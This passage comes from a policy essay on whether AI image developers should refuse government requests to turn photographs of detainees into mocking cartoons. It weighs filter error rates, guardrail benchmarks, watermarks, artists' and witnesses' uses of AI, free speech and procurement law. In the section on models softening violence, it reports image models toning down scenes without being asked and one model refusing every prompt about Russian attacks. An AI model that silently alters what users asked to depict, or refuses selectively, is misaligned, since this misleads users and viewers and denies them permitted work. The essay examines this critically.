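Supporters of a broad rule could reply that an official cartoon may reach millions of people, while a blocked edit usually inconveniences one. On these numbers, the rule is worth having if stopping one official picture does more good than about 202 wrongful blocks do harm. But an agency that is refused can hire an illustrator or run a downloaded model. If only one agency in ten gave up, the rule would wrongly block about 2,020 edits for each official picture it prevented.

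A rule against ridicule also covers private users who mock someone in custody. Suppose 1,000 of the coercion edits ridicule an identifiable person and a filter catches 80% of them. If the filter also wrongly flags 1% of all other edits, it blocks 10,790 edits, of which 800, or 7%, are ridicule. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, it blocks 1,799, and the share rises to 44%. A developer considering such a rule would need to know the filter's false alarm rate at least as much as its catch rate. At OpenAI's volume, wrongly blocking 1% of harmless pictures would mean up to 40 million mistakes a week.

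### Can a classifier follow a new rule?

Filters often recognize a type of content but misapply the rule about it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,000 cases made from 265 images and 28 policies. A policy for medical education, for example, may allow nudity that a family-safety policy blocks. The main score uses pairs of cases in which the image stays the same but the policy and the right verdict change. A model gets credit only if it is right both times, so one that gives an image the same verdict under every policy scores zero.

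GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 out of 100 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6. Llama Guard 4, which Meta built as a safety filter, scored 1.6. Song and colleagues trained their own filter, which scored 72.1, on matched pairs in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it. But that filter was right 86.3% of the time on policies like those it was trained on and 69.9% on unfamiliar ones. People were right 88% and 90% of the time. A developer that introduced a rule on mocking detainees would probably have to train its filter on examples of the rule as well as write it down.

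Training a filter on a single set of rules can make it less adaptable. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, used five sets of rules, from very permissive to very strict. They trained one model on the most permissive set, under which every test picture was safe, and it still called everything safe under the other four. Another filter, QwenGuard, flagged an antique revolver in a museum-like display although the rules allowed historical exhibits.

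Some of these test rules are about tone. In the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, the second most permissive set forbids pictures of mutilation with a "humorous or trivializing caption" and self-harm presented as beautiful, but allows satire of political leaders. So a set of rules can forbid aestheticizing harm and still allow political satire.

Applying such a rule is harder. On that set, no model scored above 23.08 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Probably few of the pictures broke those rules, which tends to lower an F1 score. Piao and colleagues don't report separate results for the clauses on tone.

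In both benchmarks, the picture and the written policy contained everything needed to reach the right verdict. A filter checking an arrest cartoon would also have to follow a new rule, but often without knowing who requested it or why.

### Five rules and six requests

A developer that wanted to respond to the White House cartoon could choose among at least five rules:

- **No new rule.** Its existing rules on harassment, deception and graphic violence stay as they are.
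- **Refuse all restyling of real coercion.** The purpose and the tone don't matter.
- **Refuse ridicule.** The model declines only to ridicule an identifiable person in distress.
- **Restrict government accounts.** Agencies agree by contract not to use the service to make entertainment out of people they hold.
- **Allow and label.** The model makes the picture and adds a provenance signal, meaning a watermark or attached record showing that AI made or edited it.

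Suppose the developer receives six requests. An immigration agency wants a comic cartoon of a weeping detainee, and a critic wants to rework that cartoon to mock the agency. A daughter wants to turn photographs of her father's detention into a comic strip. A human rights group wants a drawing of a real arrest that hides a witness's face. A police force wants a recruitment poster with fictional officers, and an instructor wants a plain diagram of how to handcuff someone safely, based on a staged photograph.

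| Request | No new rule | Refuse all restyling of real coercion | Refuse ridicule | Restrict government accounts | Allow and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's arrest cartoon | Unclear | Refuse | Refuse, if the mockery is recognizable | Refuse on the agency's account | Make |
| Critic's parody | Make | Refuse | Make, if the filter can tell who the joke is on | Make | Make |
| Daughter's comic | Make | Refuse | Make | Make | Make |
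| Drawing that hides a witness | Make, unless it is too graphic | Refuse | Make | Make | Make, though a label may cast doubt on it |
| Recruitment poster | Make | Make | Make | Make | Make |
| Training diagram | Make | Make, if the filter can tell the photograph is staged | Make | Make | Make |

A blanket refusal is the worst choice if the aim is to stop only the agency's cartoon, because it also blocks the critic, the daughter and the human rights group, who are trying to expose or describe what the state did. The police force's poster is official propaganda and may glorify force, but it shows no real person under coercion, so none of the five rules blocks it.

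In principle, the rule against ridicule handles all six requests well. It would work best on requests for exaggerated tears or a jeering crowd, which a filter can look for in the words or the picture. It would work less well on the White House cartoon, where much of the mockery comes from who posted it. A filter could reasonably allow that picture, especially if it must also allow the daughter's comic, which may look much the same. The company could still act under the rule later, when it can see how the agency used the picture.

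A contract lets the company check what the agency publishes, so it doesn't have to recognize mockery at the time of the request. But the company may hesitate to enforce the contract against a large customer, and a press officer can still get around it by using a personal account. If the company restricted immigration agencies in one country while giving other governments freer terms, it would be holding governments to different standards.

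Keeping the existing rules avoids new mistakes, but whether the agency's cartoon is allowed would still depend on how a reviewer interprets "harassment". Allowing the picture and labelling it also avoids wrongful refusals, but does nothing about the ridicule.

### Models that soften violence unasked

Image models can make violence look gentler than the user intended, but all five rules treat any charm in a picture as coming from the user. In March 2024, Makhortykh and Bareikytė tested two models, and they published the results in *Generic visuality of war* (2025). They requested "a professional photo" of each of 41 Ukrainian towns and cities under attack, occupied or liberated, naming either Russia or NATO as the force responsible. The NATO prompts described events that never happened.

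Midjourney, an American model, complied every time. Its pictures contained few people and no graphic injuries, and were often colourful and sunny. When the prompts described the Russian occupation of places such as Mariupol and Popasna, which Russia had destroyed and occupied, it mostly produced attractive views of intact streets and Orthodox churches. Although nobody had asked for a charming style, these pictures flattered the occupier more than a cartoon of the ruins would have.

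Kandinsky, a model from the majority state-owned Russian bank Sber, produced gloomier pictures with even fewer signs of fighting. It refused 49% of the prompts, including every one about a Russian attack, though it made some pictures of NATO attacks. Makhortykh and Bareikytė had already dropped prompts naming Ukraine as the force responsible, because Kandinsky refused any prompt with the word "Ukraine". They couldn't see the filter's rules, so they can't say whether a censor chose this pattern. Refusals can also serve a government by preventing people from depicting what its forces have done.

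These early 2024 models generated images from text, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would restyle a photograph. But some developers now soften pictures on purpose. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro modifies prompts to produce safer images, which it calls "implicit sanitization", while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tends either to block a request or to let harmful content through. OpenAI's thinking mode also turns harmful requests into harmless pictures. In the September test, 77% of adversarial prompts to OpenAI's main model produced a safe picture.

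Toning down a scene is often a sensible way to handle a request for gore. But if a witness asks for an accurate drawing of officers beating someone, it could turn the beating into an orderly arrest. The user might notice the change, but people who see the drawing later would not. The queer artists whom Taylor and colleagues studied had a related complaint about "hyper-positivity" in GPT-4 and DALL-E 3. A developer that worries about aestheticizing violence should at least tell users when its model has toned down a scene.

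### What a watermark can establish

Google's watermark, SynthID, is an invisible pattern in the image itself and survives resizing and screenshots. C2PA is an industry standard for a record attached to the file. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT Images 2.5.

A watermark can work well against a fake photograph. In 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in a picture that seemed to show Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

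The results were much less clear for the White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* reported that Google's detector at first found signs of Google's own AI tools in the picture, but classified it as authentic in a later test. A Google spokesperson said the company was "trying to understand the discrepancy". Two days after its first report, The Intercept changed that report's headline and published *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026). The photograph was plainly altered, but the watermark test couldn't establish whose software had altered it.

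In July, Lead Stories (2026) found a fault in SynthID checks run through Google's Gemini chatbot. When someone uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini repeated the result for the first file. Google fixed this by 16 July. It is unclear whether the fault affected the tests of the Levy Armstrong picture.

The absence of a watermark proves even less, because SynthID can identify only pictures from participating systems. OpenAI joined in May 2026, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, more than a year after the White House posted the Basora-Gonzalez cartoon. Viewers may also never learn that a picture has a watermark. Indicator audited social platforms and found them far behind on their promises to label AI content.

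Watermarks could be more useful for enforcing a rule than for informing viewers. Once an official account has posted a cartoon, anyone can see who published it and with what caption, which the filter could not. If the developer finds its own watermark in the picture, it can ask the agency to explain, and can suspend the agency's access if the post broke a contract. This would come too late to help the woman in the cartoon, but it might prevent another cartoon like it. The developer would also need records linking the picture to an account, because a watermark shows which system made a picture, not who requested it. It would also need a more reliable detector than the one that gave two different results for Levy Armstrong's photograph, or it might accuse a government of something another company's customer did.

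## Artists, witnesses and critics who need the same tool

Artists have often used drawings to make people take atrocities more seriously, and one famous example is in Studio Ghibli's style. People who have been detained or beaten by the state now use image models for similar purposes. A rule meant to block the White House cartoon could block them too, depending on how a developer words it.

### Drawings that make atrocity harder to dismiss

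Art Spiegelman's *Maus*, published in two volumes in 1986 and 1991, tells how his father, Vladek, survived Auschwitz. Spiegelman draws Jews with the heads of mice and Germans with the heads of cats. His mice bicker, bargain, go hungry and talk at length, so readers see them as people, even though Nazi propaganda had depicted Jews as vermin. Without those details, the premise sounds worse than the arrest cartoon. Spiegelman also keeps reminding readers that the heads are a device. In the second volume he draws himself at his desk as a man in a mouse mask, with a heap of bodies at his feet, and near the end he prints a photograph of Vladek in a camp uniform.

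Joe Sacco is a reporter who draws what people tell him. For *Footnotes in Gaza* (2009), he interviewed Palestinians who remembered Israeli soldiers killing civilians in Khan Younis and Rafah in November 1956. Where their memories conflicted, he drew the different versions. He also put himself in the pictures, so readers can see that somebody asked the questions and chose what to show.

The Israeli director Ari Folman served in Lebanon in 1982, when a Christian militia massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps while Israeli troops surrounded them. In *Waltz with Bashir* (2008), Folman tries to recover his memories of the massacre by talking to former comrades, and animates their recollections and dreams. In the last minutes he switches from animation to news footage of screaming women and bodies. The White House did the reverse, posting photographs first and the cartoon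 nine days later. The *Haaretz* columnist Gideon Levy called Folman's film stylish propaganda, so serious art about a massacre can face much the same complaint as a meme.

*Grave of the Fireflies* (1988), which Isao Takahata directed at Studio Ghibli, is a strong counterexample to the idea that the Ghibli look makes suffering cute. In the film, Seita and his little sister Setsuko starve after American bombers burn Kobe in 1945. Ghibli released it on a double bill with *My Neighbor Totoro*, and the children in both films have the same round faces. The soft drawing style makes the film harder to watch, because viewers grow fond of Setsuko while she slowly dies.

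In these works, the audience spends a good deal of time with the people depicted and learns about their pasts and what they have to say. The arrest cartoon shows one moment of Virginia Basora-Gonzalez's life for people to laugh at. Also, none of the four artists held the people they drew in custody.

An image model, however, makes one picture at a time, so someone who asked it to redraw a photograph of a camp prisoner as a mouse would seem to want dehumanizing propaganda, even if the picture was for a book like *Maus*. Spiegelman and the others had skill or a studio, so no filter could have stopped them, but people who can't draw may depend on a model.

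### Pictures of camps that photographers could not enter

For years, Australia sent asylum-seekers who arrived by boat to camps on Nauru and on Manus Island in Papua New Guinea, and mostly kept journalists out. The law firm Maurice Blackburn collected statements from detainees for a class action, which became moot when the government won a similar case. Australian courts usually destroy their records after seven years. To preserve the statements, the firm commissioned *Exhibit A-i*, a 2023 exhibition, website and book that combines 32 statements, drawn from 300 hours of interviews, with 134 AI-generated images.

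ABA Journal's *Generative AI creates fake images that bring to life real stories* describes how an advertising agency made the pictures. Designers used Midjourney to turn each statement into draft images, then revised them with the survivors until they matched what the survivors remembered. One image shows a boy who has sewn his mouth shut in protest. Another, based on a witness's account of a refugee who killed himself, shows a burning body.

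This process gave the survivors the control that Basora-Gonzalez lacked, but it was hard on them. A woman the journal calls Arina, who says she was sexually assaulted on Nauru, had trouble sleeping during the consultations. She cried for two hours after seeing the first rough versions, and concluded that the pictures had to accompany her story.

Hany Farid, the digital forensics expert who later examined the altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, had a different worry, that realistic pictures like these help people dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. The pictures look like photographs, and nothing on them marks them as AI-made. When The Guardian published some, it identified them as AI-generated but also captioned them as "photographs". Farid also pointed out that officials could use the same method to make the camps look better than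 they were. Midjourney's sunny views of occupied Ukrainian towns suggest that a model might do this even if officials didn't request it.

Maurice Blackburn invited this criticism by calling the result a "photo-journalistic visual account". Laura Havlin of D&AD, a design and advertising organization, asked what precedent an award for such work would set. Farid's criticism is about realism, though, and a charcoal drawing of the boy would have avoided much of it because nobody would take it for a photograph. A developer that is suspicious of every stylized picture of suffering could therefore push witnesses towards fake photographs, which do more damage to the record.

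### Hiding protesters' faces

In 2023, Amnesty International published AI-generated images about police violence during Colombia's 2021 National Strike. Many protesters had covered their faces for fear of the security forces, and some who had not were facing prosecution. Amnesty said it had consulted partner organizations in Colombia and concluded that showing real faces would expose people to reprisals, according to USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors*.

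Amnesty labelled the pictures as AI illustrations and deliberately left imperfections in them. It also used vivid colours and "a more artistic style to honor the victims", as its spokesperson put it in Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*. Critics of the arrest cartoon think an attractive style insults the person shown, but Amnesty chose one as a mark of respect. A filter that checked only for state violence in an attractive style would treat the cartoon and Amnesty's pictures alike.

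Photographers objected anyway. They had taken plenty of real pictures of the strike, and Amnesty's AI-generated ones contained mistakes, such as a Colombian flag with its stripes in the wrong order. Amnesty removed the pictures from social media because the argument was distracting people from the victims. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jumbert (2024) connects these pictures with other AI pictures of refugees and war, and suggests that such images threaten public trust and people's ability to engage with real suffering.

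Amnesty might have done better to restyle a real photograph than to invent an image. With the photographer's permission, it could have had a model redraw a photograph of the strike with different faces. The picture would have kept the correct flag and its link to a real event, and the police could not have used it to find anyone. Such a request closely resembles the White House's, except that its purpose is to make people unrecognizable.

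### Blue birds, toads and goblins

Protesters also use AI pictures that show no violence. Taiwan's Bluebird Movement began in May 2024, when more than 100,000 people demonstrated against a plan to expand the legislature's powers. The Kuomintang (KMT) and a smaller ally controlled the legislature, while President Lai Ching-te belonged to the rival Democratic Progressive Party (DPP).

For *The First Mass Protest on Threads*, Weener and Chang of Dartmouth College collected 62,321 posts from Threads, Meta's text-based social network, by searching for the movement's name over 13 months. They downloaded 21,572 images from those posts, had GPT-4o label them by content and style, and checked samples by hand.

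Many of the movement's symbols were puns. The Mandarin for "blue bird" looks and sounds like the name of the street where the protest began, so people could discuss the protest while avoiding Meta's limits on political posts. "Winter deer" sounds like another part of the address, and a whale came from a third pun. People used image models to turn these phrases into easily shared pictures of animals. Photographs of people drew the most views and likes, but drawings and other non-photographic pictures had a noticeably larger share of reposts than of views. Weener and Chang take this as a sign that people used these pictures to mobilize others. Some of them were made without AI, so the result doesn't show that AI made the difference.

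Their opponents used cute animals too. They drew Lai as a toad, because part of a word for toad sounds like his name, and circulated pictures of goblins with bluebird wings. On the other side, a roast duck stood for supporters of closer ties with China. Weener and Chang call such attacks "kawaii toxicity", after the Japanese word for cute. In Dartmouth's *How AI-Generated Cartoons Reshaped Taiwan’s 2024 Protests*, Chang describes many of these images as "mean-spirited or dehumanizing".

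Some of them may be, but a toad with a president's name is an old form of political satire, and Lai could respond to it as president. A developer that blocked images for using cuteness to hide contempt would have to block the toad too.

### What a broad refusal would have blocked

To be sure of stopping the arrest cartoon, a developer could write at least three kinds of broad rule, each of which would affect different people.

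| Picture | No restyling of photographs of real coercion | No AI pictures of real coercion | No cute ridicule of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The White House's arrest cartoon | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A comic like *Maus*, made from a prisoner's photograph | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed, if the filter understands the animals |
| *Exhibit A-i* | Allowed, because there were no photographs to restyle | Blocked | Allowed |
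| Amnesty's invented protest scenes | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Real protest photographs with the faces redrawn | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Bluebird's birds, deer and whales | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| President Lai as a toad | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

The ban on restyling would have allowed all the AI pictures that refugees' lawyers, Amnesty and the Taiwanese protesters made, because these groups invented their scenes. It would affect people who want to stay close to a real photograph, and they have a better claim to accuracy. The ban on all AI pictures of coercion would have stopped the lawyers' *Exhibit A-i*, though they could have paid illustrators instead. Ordinary rules on gore could already block some of its pictures, such as one of a razor blade in a bloody sink.

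These cases are therefore a strong argument against a broad refusal, but a much weaker one against a narrow refusal. Nobody in them was trying to ridicule a person in custody, so a rule against that would not affect them if the filter applied it correctly. The remaining objections would apply even to a narrow rule.

### Should a company judge political taste?

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang objects to AI labs deciding what people may create. That objection is stronger when the picture is political. Most Americans who approve of the Department of Homeland Security's memes are Republicans, and a company that refused to make such memes might just be imposing its staff's politics.

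That would be true of a rule such as "do not celebrate deportations", which depends on the opinion a picture expresses. Under that rule, someone could ask for a cheerful cartoon about refugees arriving but not about deportees leaving. The rule against ridiculing an identifiable person's distress in custody depends on what the picture does to that person, so a government could still use the model to praise deportation.

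Developers can test such a rule by reversing the politics. Suppose a later administration arrests an immigration officer for assaulting a detainee, photographs the officer in tears and asks for a charming cartoon. The first rule would allow that cartoon, which many people who disliked the Basora-Gonzalez picture might enjoy. The second would prohibit both pictures. Developers could run thousands of paired requests like these, changing only the politics of the person arrested, and publish the refusal rates.

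American law, however, treats neutrality more strictly than this. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the government defended a law that denied registration to trademarks that disparaged people, arguing that it was neutral because it protected every group equally. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the law allowed praise and forbade insults. By that standard, a ban on ridiculing detainees also discriminates by viewpoint, because it allows a sympathetic cartoon of Basora-Gonzalez and forbids a mocking one.

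The ruling doesn't bind a private company, but its reasoning is sound, and a developer should not claim that its own rule is morally neutral. The rule rests on the judgment that neither officials nor private individuals should make fun of people in custody, and any harassment rule rests on a similar kind of moral judgment. The rule does not favour a party, although in practice it will constrain whoever runs the police and immigration agencies more than it constrains their opponents.

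Powerful defendants make the rule harder to write. In early 2023, before any indictment, fake pictures of police wrestling Donald Trump to the ground spread widely on Twitter. Those pictures were deceptive, but an obvious caricature of a former president in a cell would be ordinary political satire. The narrow rule, as worded, might block it. A developer could add an exception for people who hold or seek high office, since they can answer back. The exception would be neutral between parties, but it would leave disputes about people such as Levy Armstrong, who is well known in Minneapolis but has far less power than a president.

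### Refusing a government that is also a customer

A developer may agree with all of this and still fear what a government will do if its model refuses. In the United States, the most relevant policy is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Under it, federal agencies may buy only large language models that are truthful when people ask for facts and that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

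The order applies to what the government buys. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. The order's definition of a language model covers systems that respond in natural language, but two of its three examples of bias involve pictures. One model had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and another had refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements while accepting the same request for other races.

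The complaint in the second example, that a model treated similar requests differently depending on who was pictured, is useful for anyone writing a rule on arrest cartoons. A developer would deserve the same complaint if its model refused to mock detained immigrants but agreed to mock detained white nationalists. If the model refused both, the developer would have a good answer, though officials who consider the arrest cartoon harmless might still call the refusal ideological.

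The White House budget office put the order into practice with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by Vought (2025). New contracts must include terms on the two principles, and sellers must hand over their acceptable use policies. Agencies may ask what kinds of output a model's filters restrict. They must apply the guidance to image tools "where practicable". The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticized it for letting sellers evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation gives a developer some room to publish a rule on ridiculing detainees along with its own evidence that the rule works evenly.

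Agencies were still tightening their procedures in October 2026. A Pentagon memo of 20 October states that compliance is mandatory and supplies contract templates that officials can adapt, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, produced a series of drafts. An early version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have provided that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the seller's discretionary policies, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

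The final clause took effect on 19 October. GSA had removed most of the language about ideological neutrality after companies objected, and a seller now has to make only "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend its use at any time. Where it applies, the clause also overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That weakens the idea of restricting government accounts by contract, because a developer could not safely rely on its standard terms to stop a federal agency from using its model to mock detainees. The developer would have to negotiate the restriction or enforce it in the model for every user.

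### What happened when Anthropic said no

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that retaliation is a real risk. Anthropic, which had won a $200 million contract in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". After Anthropic refused in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, which kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for the department.

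Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company and called the measures "illegal and baseless", according to Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The judge found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

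The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's test. A company that alleges retaliation must prove three things:

1. It engaged in protected speech.
2. The government took seriously harmful action against it.
3. The speech caused the action.

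The judges accepted the first two but rejected the third because Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years without losing any business, and the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. The dissenting judge thought the law did not authorize the designation and so did not address the question of speech. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

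If the September ruling stands, a developer that criticizes arrest cartoons has more legal protection than one that refuses to allow them in a contract. No court has ruled such cartoons unlawful, so an agency with an "all lawful uses" term could argue that it had paid for the right to make them. A company could therefore lose far more than a press office's subscription.

This is a good reason to be careful, but it does not show that refusal would be wrong. It also applies to every rule a government dislikes, including rules on deception, and a company that gave way on all of them would have no rules left for its most powerful customers. A developer can reduce the risk by publishing the rule before any dispute, applying it to every government and keeping it narrow enough that an agency loses little by following it. By those standards, a ban on ridiculing prisoners is much easier to defend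 than a ban on helping with immigration publicity.

### If the agency can get the picture elsewhere

An agency that ChatGPT refuses can run FLUX.2 [klein] on its own computer or ask an employee to draw. Suppose agencies replace a share *r* of the pictures that a developer refuses, and each picture does harm *h*. The refusal then prevents, on average,

(1 − *r*) × *h*

per picture. If *r* is close to 1, the refusal prevents almost nothing.

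The share probably varies. It may have been fairly low in March 2025, because the Ghibli craze was only days old and rival models were worse at likenesses. A press officer who had to commission a drawing might have received it too late for the joke to be topical. An agency that plans its posts in advance, or already runs a downloaded model, doesn't have that problem.

Two of the arguments against restyling, that it dulls sympathy and that it makes force look fun, depend entirely on refusal reducing the supply of such images. If the public sees the same cartoon either way, refusing does not preserve anyone's sympathy. The argument that restyling degrades the detainee still applies in that case, because a developer that refuses has declined to take part, even though she gains nothing if officials use another model to mock her.

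Philosophers disagree about how much that should count. Bernard Williams (1973) described George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Someone who counts only consequences would tell him to accept. Williams thought this answer overlooked that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

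A company can't claim George's kind of integrity as easily, because it isn't a person with lifelong convictions, though its employees may have them. Still, we don't usually excuse a printer who knowingly produces humiliating posters of a prisoner just because another printer across the street could have made them. If every printer used that excuse, nobody would be responsible for the posters.

A developer's responsibility depends on what it knows. An unexplained request to restyle a photograph gives it little reason to suspect anything. A company that has sold an immigration agency an account, seen the agency's posts and renewed the contract has taken part much more knowingly. This supports refusing the cases a developer can recognize, but not blocking a detainee's daughter as a precaution, because the company would then be avoiding complicity by denying her the tool.

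### Free speech and the right to decline

In American law, the First Amendment gives the government no right of its own against private citizens, so it does not support defenders who may also call refusal censorship. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a 1973 case about broadcasting that the amendment protects the press from the government and gives the government no similar protection.

The government can still express opinions. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a city could choose which monuments to display in its park without giving equal space to other views. On the same principle, the White House may publish memes in favour of deportation without publishing any against it. This frees the government from a duty to be neutral, but it does not oblige anyone to make its monuments or memes. An official who posts a cartoon as a private citizen, on a personal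 account and without using the powers of the job, has the same rights as anyone else.

If officials ordered OpenAI to block cartoons mocking immigration officers, people who wanted to make them would have a serious constitutional complaint, but they would not if OpenAI made that decision itself. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that the free-speech clause generally restricts only the government, even when a private company runs a forum where the public speaks.

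Developers may have speech rights too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that social platforms engage in protected expression when they select and remove posts according to their own standards. The law is less settled on whether the same applies to a developer whose model declines to make a picture. Anti-discrimination laws prohibit businesses from turning people away for certain reasons, such as race. Otherwise, a private developer may decline the press office's request, the protester's or both.

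The protester, then, has no better legal claim on the developer than the White House does. If a filter blocks a protester's parody of the arrest cartoon, the protester can complain to the company or use another tool, but usually can't sue. An agency has a press office, a budget and millions of followers, so it can cope with a mistaken refusal more easily than a protester or a former detainee can.
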